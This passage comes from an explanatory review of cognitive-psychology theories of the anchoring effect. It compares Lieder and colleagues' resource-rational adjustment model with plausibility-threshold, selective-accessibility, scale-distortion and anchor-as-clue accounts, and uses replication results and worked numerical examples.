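Within each experiment, the estimated number of adjustments changes as the account predicts: people make fewer when a second task makes thinking harder and more when accuracy is rewarded. Comparisons between experiments mean little because the size of each adjustment is also fitted. In the third Simmons study, for example, the adjustments are tiny, and their large number seems to compensate for their size.

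Lieder and colleagues explain the difference between 8 adjustments for self-generated anchors and 29 for provided ones by noting that self-generated anchors usually lie closer to the correct value. This fits the idea that the number of adjustments is chosen for an environment, if questions with self-generated anchors count as one environment and questions with provided anchors as another. But the best number grows only with the logarithm of the distance between the anchor and the correct value. If the share of the bias left after each step, *r*, is 0.8 and the cost per step is the same, 21 extra steps are worth taking only when the anchors are about 100 times as far away. If *r* is 0.95, the anchors need to be only about three times as far away. The explanation therefore works only if each step removes a small share of the bias.

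The fitted costs are harder to accept. To get 14 steps under memory load and 60 without it, the cost per adjustment had to be 4.58% of the error cost with the load and 0.003% without it, a ratio of about 1,500. Remembering eight letters surely does not raise the cost of an adjustment that much. In 2012, Lieder and colleagues fitted an earlier version of the model to one of the same experiments and estimated costs of 0.31 and 0.18, which differ by less than a factor of two.

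The gap probably arises because the data give little information about the cost when people adjust all the way, as those with nothing to memorise did. Once a simulated search has covered the full distance, further steps hardly change its average answer, so 60 steps may fit about as well as 40 or 100, and a cost of 0.003% about as well as one many times higher. The same is true of the 1,000 steps in the Simmons study. These estimates show that people searched longer in one condition than in the other, but they can't show that people searched for the best length of time. To test that, an experimenter has to set the costs and compare people's stopping points with the best ones.

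The best number of adjustments depends on the average distance, the cost of time and the speed of the search, none of which a participant knows when an experiment begins. Lieder and colleagues leave open how the mind approximates this number and how people might learn it from experience. People could get some information from the search itself. In the five-step search that started three standard deviations above the mean, the first move inward made the estimate eight times as probable, while the last, which was the same size, made it only 2.8 times as probable. Someone who noticed that their changes had stopped making much difference could stop there, without choosing a number in advance. But they would then take more steps from distant anchors, and the linear growth of the bias with distance would need another explanation.

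## Adjusting until the answer seems plausible

In the two main theories of stepwise adjustment before the resource-rational model, people stop adjusting when an answer seems good enough, so they do not have to choose a number of steps in advance. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich developed the first theory between 2001 and 2006 for self-generated anchors, and Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson revised it in 2010 to cover provided anchors as well.

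### Stopping at the near edge

In Epley and Gilovich's theory, people check whether the value they have in mind is a plausible answer. If it isn't, they adjust it in the direction they know to be right and check again, until they reach a plausible value. An American who wants to know when George Washington became president might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and try 1777, then 1779, and so on. People usually find a range of values plausible and stop at the edge nearest the anchor, so their estimates are too close to it.

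Epley and Gilovich limited the theory to self-generated anchors because the evidence seemed to require it. If people adjust from an anchor, paying them for accuracy should make them check more strictly and adjust further. But payment had almost never reduced the effect of provided anchors, and by 2001 many researchers doubted that people adjusted at all. In their *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), people who described their thinking aloud mentioned adjustment only when they had come up with the anchor themselves. In a second study, people who nodded while answering stayed closer to self-generated anchors than people who shook their heads, as expected if nodding makes people more willing to accept a value. Epley and Gilovich thought provided anchors work differently, by bringing to mind facts that fit the anchor.

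Epley and Gilovich added evidence in three later papers. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) showed that adjustments from self-generated anchors tend to fall short of the true answer. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005) reported that paying people for accuracy and warning them about anchoring both changed their answers when the anchors were self-generated, but not when the experimenter provided them. The forewarning experiment was small, with 48 people at a train station near Boston, who each answered six questions with each kind of anchor. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), they argued from two studies that people stop adjusting once they reach a plausible value, and from three more that people go further only if they are able and willing to. People who had drunk alcohol or were memorising letters adjusted less, while people who enjoy thinking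 hard adjusted more.

Epley, Keysar and colleagues applied the same idea to judging how something looks to another person. People start from their own point of view and adjust it. They adjust less when short of time and more when rewarded for accuracy.

The letter-memorising study also raises a difficulty for the theory. People with nothing to memorise covered 101% of the distance to the correct value on average, so they went past the near edge of the range of plausible values around it. The theory allows for this, because these people were free to look for a better answer. But it does not specify how far past the edge a willing person will go, so it can fit almost any adjustment that reaches the edge or goes beyond it.

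### Replications of the load and forewarning effects

Larger studies have not confirmed these influences on adjustment. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the warning experiment with 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents. The warning described an estate agent swayed by the price of the last house she assessed, and asked people to adjust enough to be accurate. It slightly increased adjustment in one sample, made no difference in another and reduced adjustment in the third. Across nearly 600 people, about twelve times the original number, it had no reliable overall effect.

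In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (2024), Röseler, Bögler and colleagues ran three replications with 657 people in total. Anchoring was robust, but its size did not depend on memory load, a warning or how much people enjoy thinking. This held for both self-generated and provided anchors. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a catalogue entry on replications of the 2006 paper, also lists a failed replication from 2021, in which Kroworsch and colleagues found evidence against an effect of forewarning.

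The null result for memory load matters beyond Epley and Gilovich's theory, because the case for the resource-rational model also includes the original finding. The result is not decisive, since load did strengthen the effect of provided anchors in the 1,968-person experiment. Still, the difference between 72% and 101% probably overstates the effect of memorising eight letters. Simmons and his co-authors did reproduce the incentive effect for a self-generated anchor while testing their own theory.

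### Knowing which way to go

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, proposed that people adjust from every anchor but sometimes adjust back towards it. In their example, a person estimates the number of hairs on a buffalo after considering the number 500,000. Someone who knows only that buffaloes are hairy might guess 520,000. If an experimenter then offers money for accuracy, this person has no reason to go higher, and may retreat for fear of having gone too far or in the wrong direction. Someone who starts from 10 hairs knows that the answer is higher, and will probably use any extra effort to move further up.

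On this account, paying people for accuracy doesn't reduce the effect of provided anchors because people usually can't tell whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor. With self-generated anchors, people choose numbers they know to be too high or too low. When Simmons and colleagues collected the questions from Epley and Gilovich's experiments and asked 105 people which way to adjust, their average certainty was 5.6 on a seven-point scale for self-generated anchors and 4.6 for provided ones.

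They tested the first step in the argument by asking 179 students whether their own estimates were probably too high or too low. Among students who judged whether Detroit and Phoenix are more or less than 1,200 miles apart, only 27% thought they had adjusted too little. Among those told that the distance is less than 1,200 miles, 51% thought they had.

In the main experiment, 249 students answered ten questions, such as the length of the Mississippi, for which the anchor was 1,200 or 3,500 miles. Half the students were told whether the true value was above or below the anchor, and the other half had to judge this for themselves. Half of each group could win $100 for being the most accurate. The prize moved estimates away from the anchors only among students who had been told the direction. Their anchoring index, calculated here from means, was lower with the prize on all ten questions.

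Knowing the direction also reduced the average index from 0.51 to 0.32, which is not surprising because it stops people from adjusting the wrong way. The claim about effort depends on the further reduction from the prize. The statistical evidence for that in this one experiment was modest, with a *p*-value just under .05 for the difference between the two groups' responses to the prize.

Simmons and colleagues then dropped the explicit hint and instead made some anchors so implausible that students could tell which way to adjust. They asked 127 students questions such as whether the comedy *Seinfeld*, which first aired in 1989, began before or after 1995 (a plausible anchor) or 2005 (an implausible one). The students first answered eight such questions without a reward. They could then revise their estimates, and accurate revisions improved their chance of winning a $50 gift certificate.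 On average, they moved 0.26 standard deviations further from the implausible anchors and 0.07 back towards the plausible ones. An experiment with 57 students, which compared paying for accuracy with not paying, found the same pattern, though with weaker evidence.

In the last experiment, people estimated either the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human or the average temperature of a bobcat. Many people generate the same anchor for both questions, the normal human temperature of 98.6°F, but only the first question makes the direction of adjustment obvious. Simmons and colleagues recruited 331 people and analysed the 225 who knew that temperature, said they had used it and had not looked up the answer. When a correct answer could win a gift card, people revised their estimates of the human record away from 98.6°F by 0.24 standard deviations, and their estimates for the bobcat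 back towards it by 0.21.

These results are good evidence that the distinction between self-generated and provided anchors is the wrong one to draw. Paying people for accuracy made them adjust further from provided anchors when the direction was clear, but not from a self-generated anchor when the direction was unclear. The results are weaker evidence that adjustment is the only process involved. Simmons and colleagues did not claim that it was, and thought people could adjust from an anchor while also recalling facts that fit it.

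### One question under two stopping rules

In the resource-rational model, as in the theory of Simmons and colleagues, people adjust from both kinds of anchor and may change direction on the way. But in this model the mind sets the number of steps before the search begins, whereas in both earlier theories people stop at the first value that seems plausible enough.

Suppose again that a person is estimating the boiling point of water on Everest, and their posterior has a mean of 160°F and a standard deviation of 17°F. They count any value within one standard deviation of the mean as plausible, and adjust by 10°F at a time. They start from 212°F, try 202°F, 192°F and 182°F, and accept 172°F because it is below 177°F, the upper limit of what they find plausible. Under a preset rule of five steps, each of which leaves 80% of the bias, the average estimate is 177°F. The two answers are similar,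 so we can't tell the rules apart from this question alone.

The difference appears if the person misremembers the boiling point at sea level as 232°F.

| Rule | Starting from 212°F | Starting from 232°F |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first plausible value | 172°F after four steps | 172°F after six steps |
| Always take five steps | 177°F on average | 184°F on average |

A more distant anchor takes more time but does not increase the bias if people adjust until they reach a plausibility threshold, whereas it increases the bias but not the time if they take a preset number of steps. People who share this posterior and step size would all answer 172°F under the threshold rule, but their answers would vary under the preset rule, and some would be below 160°F.

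Each rule explains some of the known effects of an anchor's distance. A threshold explains why moving an absurd anchor further out adds little to the bias, as Chapman and Johnson found. It doesn't easily explain why plausible anchors also affect estimates, since, as Strack and Mussweiler (1997) pointed out, a person can adjust to the edge of the plausible range only from outside it.

The size of those effects makes the problem worse. If people accepted every plausible anchor as their estimate, high and low anchors inside the plausible range would produce estimates as far apart as the anchors, an anchoring index of 100%. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an index of just under 50%. Their anchors were about one standard deviation above and below the middle of other people's estimates, assuming those follow a bell curve. To produce that index by stopping at the edge of the plausible range, people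 would have to reject everything more than about half a standard deviation from the middle, which is more than 60% of the distribution. That may be less odd than it looks, because a group's estimates can vary more than any one member's beliefs.

Simmons and colleagues have a simpler solution. In their version, people first decide whether the answer is above or below the anchor, then adjust at least once before checking whether a value is plausible. Their data support this. In the experiment that asked whether the average August high in Miami is above or below 86°F, a plausible anchor, fewer than 3% of all responses were missing or equal to the anchor.

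People may check more than plausibility when they adjust. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests that they also avoid adjustments that feel too large. In one of its studies, participants adjusted less after considering whether the outcome would fall within a small distance of the anchor than after considering the same question for a larger distance. People who avoid large adjustments could stop before reaching values they find plausible.

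### Whether one threshold can serve every question

Lieder and colleagues object that no single plausibility threshold works both for questions people are sure about and for questions they are unsure about. The problem is clearest when the threshold is a fixed probability. On the Everest question, the most probable value has a probability of about 2.3% per degree. Suppose the same person is also asked for the surface temperature of Venus, and their posterior is ten times as wide, so that no value has a probability above 0.23% per degree. With a threshold of 1%, they would never find an acceptable temperature for Venus. With a threshold of 0.2%, they would accept 197°F for Everest, although they think 160°F is almost eleven times as probable.

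A defender of the threshold can answer that people judge plausibility relative to their own uncertainty. People might accept any value in the middle 70% of their posterior, and so stop within about 18°F of the mean for Everest and within about 180°F for Venus. The same 70% setting works for both questions. This rule also explains why people who are less sure stay closer to the anchor. The resource-rational model can explain that only if uncertain people do not take correspondingly larger steps.

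A person has to know the overall shape of their posterior to tell whether a value lies in its middle 70%. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm is appealing because it avoids this work by comparing only two values at a time. A stopping rule could use the same kind of comparison. For example, a person could stop when the next step would make the estimate less than one and a half times as probable as the current one. With steps of 10°F, this rule gives 172°F for Everest. For Venus, the person would accept an anchor three standard deviations from the mean, because the posterior is so wide that a 10°F step hardly changes the probability. The rule needs larger steps when people are less certain, and nobody has shown how they would choose the step size.

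The defender can also point out that no single preset number of steps suits every experiment either, since the numbers that Lieder and colleagues fitted range from 5 to 1,000. Lieder and colleagues can explain part of this variation by differences in cost. A threshold theorist can likewise suppose that people set stricter standards when accuracy is rewarded, but has no formula for how much stricter.

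### Reasoned and random directions

Epley and Gilovich assumed that people know which way to adjust. Simmons and colleagues assumed that people form a belief about the direction and may revise it. In the resource-rational model, people don't need a belief about the direction.

Telling people which way to adjust can matter even if they search at random. Suppose someone's posterior for the length of the Mississippi is a bell curve centred on the anchor of 1,200 miles, with a standard deviation of 500 miles. Extra steps will not change their average estimate, because the answer is as likely to lie on one side as the other. If they then learn that the river is longer than 1,200 miles, the lower half of the posterior disappears and its mean rises to about 1,600. Extra steps now raise the average estimate, so paying people to take more of them has a visible effect.

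A random search that begins at the anchor has more trouble explaining why people moved back towards it on the bobcat question. Such a search tends to get further from the anchor or, after burn-in, to keep its average distance. Lieder and colleagues criticise Simmons's theory because they think it implies that people would constantly alternate between moving away from the anchor and moving back. That reading seems too strict, because Simmons and colleagues predict a reversal only when someone thinks they have gone too far, and someone who is sure of the direction could take many steps the same way.

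### Does adjustment run one way?

Few experiments observe the individual steps. In one by Frech and colleagues, participants in a price negotiation wrote down each adjustment they made. They moved in one direction, in smaller and smaller steps. This fits diminishing progress better than equal steps up to the edge of the plausible range. But people negotiating a price normally make concessions in one direction, so the result may not carry over to guessing the length of a river.

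The time-pressure studies in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* also tested one-way adjustment. Röseler and his co-authors used a version of Epley and Gilovich's theory in which a person's total adjustment depends on the size of each jump, the pause between jumps and the number of jumps. In three of their four studies, they told participants whether the true value was above or below the anchor, which gave them good reason to adjust in only that direction.

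Two studies used ordinary typed answers and found clear anchoring. In one, 180 people estimated river lengths. Half of them had a limit of about two minutes and finished in less than half the usual time. The gap between their estimates after high and low anchors was 1,629 km, compared with 1,507 km for people without a limit, a difference well within chance. In the other study, with 368 people, those under time pressure took 4.2 seconds per question instead of 9.9, and the anchoring effect was no larger. This second result is flawed because the analysis left out 52 people who missed the seven-second limit, and time pressure may have affected them most. People in a hurry may also adjust faster instead of stopping sooner.

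Röseler and his co-authors concluded that psychologists should stop assuming that adjustment goes one way, and proposed that people move away from the anchor and then partly back. They suggested this could also explain the failed replications, since memory load might reduce the number of steps without changing where people end up. The experiments did not record any steps, so they are evidence against steady movement over several seconds, but only indirect evidence for movement in both directions.

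Allowing adjustments in both directions doesn't remove the difficulty either, because the resource-rational model does this and still predicts that extra time reduces the bias. If people are just as biased with twice as long to think, they either finished adjusting within the first few seconds or adjust towards a value that the anchor has already shifted. In the river study, the gap of about 1,500 km remained when people had as long as they liked, so unfinished adjustment is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

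## Explanations without stepwise adjustment

When people estimated river lengths with no time limit, their answers after high and low anchors were still about 1,500 km apart. The anchor may have affected which facts they recalled, how they used the scale of kilometres, or how long they believed the rivers to be, rather than where their search began. Psychologists have built a theory of anchoring on each of these ideas, and none of these theories requires people to move step by step from the anchor to an answer.

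According to Lieder and colleagues, theories without stepwise adjustment gained support because payment, warnings and time pressure had mostly failed to change the effect of provided anchors, so researchers looked for a mechanism that does not depend on effort.

The simplest explanation without stepwise adjustment was numeric priming, the idea that a number a person has just seen comes to mind more easily when they look for an answer. In 1996 Timothy Wilson and colleagues found anchoring in people who had merely copied out five pages of numbers. But Bahník (2021) writes in *Anchoring without scale distortion* that the studies supporting numeric priming tend not to replicate.

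### Recalling facts that fit the anchor

The most influential alternative is selective accessibility, which Strack and Mussweiler proposed in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997). Suppose someone has to say whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles. Strack and Mussweiler think this person considers whether the river could be 3,000 miles long and looks for facts that suggest it is, such as that it runs from the northern border of the United States to the southern one. Someone comparing the river with 200 miles might think only of its course through Louisiana. When the experimenter then asks for the actual length, these facts are fresh in mind, and people base their estimates on them.

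Looking for facts that fit a suggested value is a reasonable way to test it, so people may do well on the comparison. The problem arises with the second question, which suggests no value, because people answer it with facts they gathered for the comparison.

The theory does not apply to everyone. People who already know the river's length use it for both questions, so the anchor has no effect on them. People who face an absurd anchor, such as 25,000 miles, can reject it without recalling anything about the Mississippi, because no river is that long. Strack and Mussweiler allowed that people might then adjust to the edge of what they find plausible. They mainly wanted to explain the effects of plausible anchors, such as those in a 1987 study by Northcraft and Neale, in which people valued a house with a listing price of $74,900 after seeing prices between $65,900 and $83,900. Theories with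 a plausibility threshold have trouble explaining the effects of such anchors.

In the first of their three experiments, 32 students at Würzburg said whether a dimension of the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral was larger or smaller than a number of metres, which the instructions described as randomly chosen. Half the students then estimated the same dimension, and half estimated a different one, for instance the gate's width after a question about its height. Estimates after the high anchor were 1.75 standard deviations above those after the low anchor when the dimension was the same, but only 0.24 above when it was different. For the gate, mean estimates after the high and low anchors were 82.5 m and 30 m for the same dimension, and 45 m and 32.3 m for a different one. If the number alone caused the effect, switching from height to width should have made little difference, since both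 are lengths in metres.

The second experiment, also with 32 students, produced a bias in the opposite direction. Some students compared the Antarctic winter temperature with −20°C or −50°C and then estimated the winter temperature in Hawaii. Those with the higher anchor gave a lower estimate, 22.3°C against 23.3°C. The same happened when students compared Aristotle's year of birth with an anchor and then estimated Immanuel Kant's. Strack and Mussweiler explained that facts about a very different object do not apply to the new one, so people use them as a contrast. The resource-rational model has no obvious way to produce this result, because a search that starts at a number and stops early ends up too close to it. But with only eight people in each condition, a one-degree difference is weak evidence.

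In the third experiment, 67 students answered questions on a computer, with anchors that were either plausible or wildly implausible, such as 45,000 km for the length of the river Elbe. Converted back from the logarithms in the paper, the times show that students typically took about 7.2 seconds to compare a quantity with a plausible anchor and 6.5 seconds with an implausible one. They then took about 4.4 seconds to give an estimate after a plausible anchor and 6.6 seconds after an implausible one. The longer students spent comparing a quantity with a plausible anchor, the less time they needed for the estimate, but the correlation was weak (−0.21), and it was practically zero with implausible anchors.

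Strack and Mussweiler concluded that the effort of comparing had brought useful facts to mind. But the slow estimates after implausible anchors also fit any theory in which people take more steps, and so more time, when they start further away, but not a search with the same number of steps for every question. People may also begin forming an estimate while they are still comparing, which would leave them less to do afterwards whether they recall facts, search through values, or both.

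On this theory, working harder helps much less than the resource-rational model implies. A person who thinks longer about the same slanted facts will reach the same slanted answer, and will improve only by thinking of different facts. People may not suspect facts they produced themselves, so a warning or a cash prize does little to help them. Strack and Mussweiler suggested instead making people compare the quantity with two numbers rather than one, so that they would consider more than one possibility. Both theories imply that knowledgeable people should show less bias, here because they already have the answer or a wider range of facts, and in the resource-rational model because a narrow posterior speeds up the search.

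### Looking for the recalled facts

Selective accessibility was for years nearly the standard explanation, and the experimental paper *Anchoring Revisited* reports that it was accepted as sufficient to explain the effects of anchors. But its central claim is about what comes to mind, which the three 1997 experiments inferred from estimates and response times.

Mussweiler and Strack looked for more direct evidence in *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000). They had people compare the average price of a German car with a high or a low figure and then decide as fast as they could whether strings of letters were words. People recognised names associated with expensive cars, such as Mercedes, faster after the high figure, and recognised names associated with cheaper cars faster after the low one. This is what we would expect if the comparison had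 already brought to mind cars in the anchor's price range.

Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, ran four experiments with a test from this earlier work and a fifth with a different method. None of the five produced evidence of selective accessibility, though Harris and colleagues found anchoring itself strikingly robust. They also concluded that the theoretical basis of some earlier tests was shaky, and advised against using them to detect selective accessibility. If the test is poor, both the original success and the later failures are weak evidence about whether the theory is true.

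Bahník used a simpler method in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021). After people had compared an object with an anchor, he asked them to name an example from the same category and then to estimate the object's value. If a high anchor brings high-valued members of the category to mind, the examples should have had high values. They were no closer to the anchor than expected by chance, but people who named examples with higher values did give higher estimates. People therefore seem to use what comes to mind, as the theory says, but the anchor did not influence what came to mind.

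*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, which also argues against the older adjustment theory, cites these two papers and calls selective accessibility falsified. That seems somewhat too strong. Bahník's method would miss facts about the object itself, such as that the Mississippi crosses the whole country, because they are not examples of other rivers. *Similarity, multiple estimations and the anchoring effect* also provides some evidence for selective accessibility. People made several estimates after a single comparison, in one study about aircraft and in another about hotels, and anchoring was stronger the more the estimated object resembled the one they had compared. Selective accessibility predicts this pattern because facts about one aircraft are more useful for judging a similar one, but someone who took the anchor as a hint would also find it more informative about similar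 objects.

A more recent difficulty is that anchoring does not seem to need memory. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task* (2026) reports that the effect persists when people in a virtual environment can directly access the information they need for the estimate and sample it much as they would in real life. Selective recall can't explain this if people have nothing to recall. A defender would have to extend the theory to say that the anchor influences what people look at as well as what they remember.

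### A distorted scale

In 2012 the marketing researchers Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed that an anchor changes how people use numbers without changing their idea of the object, an effect they called scale distortion. On this account, someone who has just thought about the weight of a raccoon will find 1,000 pounds a very large weight. Asked about a giraffe, they picture the same animal as before but choose a smaller number to describe it, because their sense of how heavy a given number of pounds is has been distorted.

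Their main evidence comes from sequences of estimates. People who first estimated the weight of a lighter animal gave lower estimates for a giraffe, but an earlier judgment on a different scale usually made no difference. In a 2013 follow-up, Mochon and Frederick found that estimates of a camera's price moved towards an anchor about as much when people had compared the anchor with the price of a GPS device as when they had compared it with the camera's price. Comparing the camera with another object instead of a number had no effect.

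Selective accessibility has trouble explaining both results. Facts about GPS devices are of little use in judging cameras, and a comparison with another object should bring facts to mind as readily as a comparison with a number. But Strack and Mussweiler had found that changing the dimension from height to width removed most of the effect, even though the unit stayed the same. Frederick and Mochon would need to explain why metres of height and metres of width count as different scales. They restrict the theory to similar objects, since a raccoon's weight influences the estimate for a giraffe and a tricycle's weight does not. This restriction makes the theory harder to refute.

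If the anchor changes the scale and not the person's idea of the giraffe, then thinking more about the giraffe should not reduce the bias. The bias should fade when the person considers other numbers on the same scale, because those numbers distort the scale again. In the resource-rational model, by contrast, the bias fades as the person keeps searching for the answer, and other questions have no effect on it.

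Bahník tested this in *Anchoring without scale distortion* with 512 people in Prague. An on-screen slot machine spun three digits to produce an anchor between 1 and 1,000, and participants said whether an object such as the Eiffel Tower or the Angel Falls was larger or smaller than that many metres. After doing this for 13 objects, they estimated all 13 in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate.

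Any distortion from the original anchor should have worn off by then, yet going from the lowest anchor to the highest raised the estimate by 234 metres on average, an anchoring index of about 23%. The effect appeared for every object and at every position in the sequence. The number people had used most recently should have distorted the scale most, but it had little effect. A preceding estimate 1,000 metres higher raised the next one by about 35 metres, and the anchor from the preceding object had no detectable effect.

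Scale distortion theory might be rescued if people formed their estimates during the comparison and remembered them, or if they treated the height of each tower as a separate scale. Bahník finds the first possibility hard to reconcile with the results on cameras and GPS devices, because people who compared a GPS device with an anchor did not yet know that they would have to price a camera. The second, he adds, would mean that scale distortion affects far fewer judgments than psychologists had thought. He still thinks scale distortion is the best explanation for the influence of one unrelated estimate on the next, an effect that replicates but is small. In *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (2016), Harris and Speekenbrink found that under some conditions an anchor on one scale can affect a judgment on another, which weakens the claim that the unit has to match.

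In a study of flight distances in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, people marked their estimates on a line that ran from 0 to 1,300 km instead of giving a number. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the estimate by about 56 km. This result does not clearly support scale distortion, even though a line with labelled ends keeps the scale fixed, because the hints also gave the direction. For a distance of 411 km, some people learned that it was more than about 247 km and others that it was less than about 575 km. The first group's estimates were higher, at about 630 km against 440 km, but anyone who knew nothing else would also have guessed higher after being told that the distance was above some value.

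Bahník's experiment also matters for the resource-rational model because, if the search begins when a person makes the estimate, participants must have remembered 13 arbitrary numbers, each with its object, well enough to start from the right one. Other studies have found effects after much longer delays. Mussweiler reported in 2001 that an anchor still affected estimates a week later. Yoon and Fong found in 2019 that anchors affected how much people valued goods eight weeks later, whether or not they could recall the anchor correctly. Participants therefore seem to have been influenced mostly at the time of the comparison. The resource-rational model could accommodate this if people begin to search while comparing, store the unfinished estimate and reuse it later, but Lieder and colleagues' model of a single search does not include such a step.

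### The anchor as a clue

In the 1970s the philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners work out what speakers mean by assuming that the speakers are cooperative, which includes saying things that are true and relevant. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz has applied this to experiments. Participants have no reason to think a researcher would ask a pointless question, so when the researcher mentions a number, they take it to be close to the truth.

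Zhang and Schwarz (2013) used the same reasoning to explain why precise anchors influence estimates more than round ones. A seller who asks for $4,985 seems to have worked out what the item is worth, while one who asks for $5,000 may be guessing. If this explanation is right, precision should not matter when a machine picks the number at random, because a random number carries no information about the item's value. In the resource-rational model, the precision of a starting point makes no difference in either case.

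The usual objection is that anchoring persists even when nobody could take the number as a clue. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack stress in *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter, that the bias occurs with clearly uninformative anchors and when people try to resist it. In the third experiment of 1997, students compared Gandhi's age at death with either 140 or 9, numbers no cooperative speaker would suggest. Those given 140 guessed on average that he died at about 67, and those given 9 guessed 50.

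The objection is limited because people had to be told that an anchor was random, and they may not have believed it. Bahník made the randomness as visible as he could, with spinning digits and advance notice of the range, but still accepted that some participants may have treated the numbers as informative. Even if everyone believed that a number was random, a persistent bias would show only that clues are not the whole explanation, and they could still account for a good part of ordinary anchoring.

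Turner and Schley (2016) treat the anchor as one more piece of information. Their Anchor Integration Model combines it with a person's beliefs about the quantity to produce an estimate. They offer the model as a descriptive tool for measuring anchoring, with one version for comparing groups and another for comparing individuals, and fitted both to data from two experiments. The model does not describe the mental process between the question and the answer.

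The idea is easiest to see in a simplified case where both sources are bell curves. Let *u* be the standard deviation of the person's own belief, and *c* the typical distance they expect between a number in such a question and the truth. Probability theory then gives the best estimate as a weighted average of the anchor and the person's own best guess, where

weight on the anchor = *u*² ÷ (*u*² + *c*²)

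Suppose someone thinks a river is about 1,500 miles long, give or take 500, and expects numbers in quiz questions to be off by about 1,000 miles. The weight on the anchor is 500² ÷ (500² + 1,000²), or 20%. If the question mentions 3,000 miles, their estimate moves 20% of the way there, to 1,800 miles. This person has made no error, because 20% is the right weight for a clue this weak.

A person who is twice as unsure, with a standard deviation of 1,000 miles, should put 50% of the weight on the anchor. The formula therefore explains why unsure people lean more on anchors, whereas the resource-rational model must also assume that unsure people don't take larger steps. If the number comes from a wheel of fortune, *c* is infinite and the weight is zero. The formula handles absurd anchors badly, because a question about 25,000 miles would move the less unsure person's estimate to 6,200. A sensible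 listener would decide that such a number was no clue, so *c* has to grow as the anchor becomes less believable. This would also explain why raising an absurd anchor further adds little to the bias.

### Evidence and starting point

Choplin and Tawney, in *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects*, proposed modelling anchoring with the psychologist Norman Anderson's integration model, which combines pieces of information in a similar weighted average. They noted that the researcher has to know what people would have answered without the anchor. The average estimate in the resource-rational model has the same form, so researchers can't distinguish the theories from one set of median estimates after high and low anchors. The theories differ in how the anchor's weight arises. In the resource-rational model it is *r*^*t*, the share of the bias left after *t* steps, which shrinks towards zero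 as people keep searching. If the anchor is a clue, its weight depends on how much the person trusts it compared with their own knowledge, and more thought does not make the clue less informative.

The anchor can be both a clue and the starting point of the search for the same person. The clue changes the posterior, which determines where the search heads. The next table continues the river example. The person's best guess without the anchor is 1,500 miles, the anchor is 3,000, and each step of the search leaves 80% of the bias.

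| Steps | Clue only | Starting point only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,800 | 1,992 | 2,193 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 1,661 | 1,929 |
| 20 | 1,800 | 1,517 | 1,814 |
| 40 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,800 |

After ten steps, someone who only starts from the anchor is closer to their own best guess than someone who only takes it as a clue. With unlimited time, the starting point has no effect, but a clue still adds 300 miles. If giving people more time closes part of the gap, that part came from the starting point. The remaining gap comes from a lasting influence, which could be a clue or a slanted set of facts.

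Unlimited time in this sense means unlimited time working on the question. The eight-week delay in Yoon and Fong's study does not qualify, because nobody spent it thinking about the price of the goods.

This distinction changes how to read the experiments in which time pressure had no effect. In the river study, Röseler and his co-authors presented the anchors as hints. In the other study with typed answers, each anchor appeared on the screen for five seconds as an example answer from another participant. Both presentations invite people to treat the number as information, and if they do, the gap between high and low anchors should remain however long they think. Röseler and his co-authors raise this possibility for the second study, comparing it with experiments on taking advice. People in those experiments usually give other people's opinions less weight than their own, and there is no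 reason why a shortage of time should change that weight. The two studies are therefore better evidence that anchors can act as clues than that starting points do not matter.

The idea that people treat the anchor as a clue does not by itself explain why money sometimes reduces anchoring. The $100 prize that Simmons and his co-authors offered moved estimates away from the anchors when people knew whether the right answer was higher or lower. But a prize does not change how informative a number is, so someone who had already given the clue its proper weight would gain nothing from further effort. The result is easier to understand if people had not finished working out their answers.

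### Retrieval and search together

Lieder and colleagues respond to the selective-accessibility theory by suggesting that people may have to both retrieve knowledge and search for an estimate that fits it. Their algorithm seems to require some retrieval, because at each step a person judges which of two values better fits what they know. If the comparison question has brought to mind mostly facts that fit the anchor, the person will judge candidate values against a posterior biased toward the anchor. The search will then head toward the wrong value, and people who search for longer will settle there.

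Selective recall therefore shifts the value that the search approaches, as a clue does, but a clue shifts it for a good reason. A person who recalls only the facts that fit 3,000 miles knows as much as before but uses less of that knowledge, and would reach a different answer if other facts came to mind.

The conference paper *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* similarly argues that neither process alone explains all anchoring effects. It describes selective accessibility as sampling information from a biased pool, which is close to what a slanted posterior would mean in the resource-rational model.

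The reply makes the resource-rational model more realistic but harder to test, because search can explain an anchor effect that fades with time and retrieval can explain one that does not. To distinguish them, a researcher has to measure what people recall separately from what they estimate. Asking people for an example, as Bahník did, is a rough way to do this, and it could be combined with different time limits. If the gap between estimates after high and low anchors shrank with extra time while the examples stayed the same, people would be searching. If the examples differed between the groups and the gap stayed, the comparison with the anchor would have changed the information people retrieved.

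## Other models in which the mind samples its answers

In the resource-rational model, a person answering a question runs one chain and reports its final value. Someone who kept track of the chain's earlier values could also judge how probable something is or how confident to be. Several researchers have built models on this idea. They agree with Lieder and colleagues that people sample their answers, but differ on how people move from one sample to the next, when they stop and why their answers are biased. Their models predict probability judgments, confidence and response times as well as estimates, so they offer more ways to test whether people sample.

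### Probabilities from a short chain

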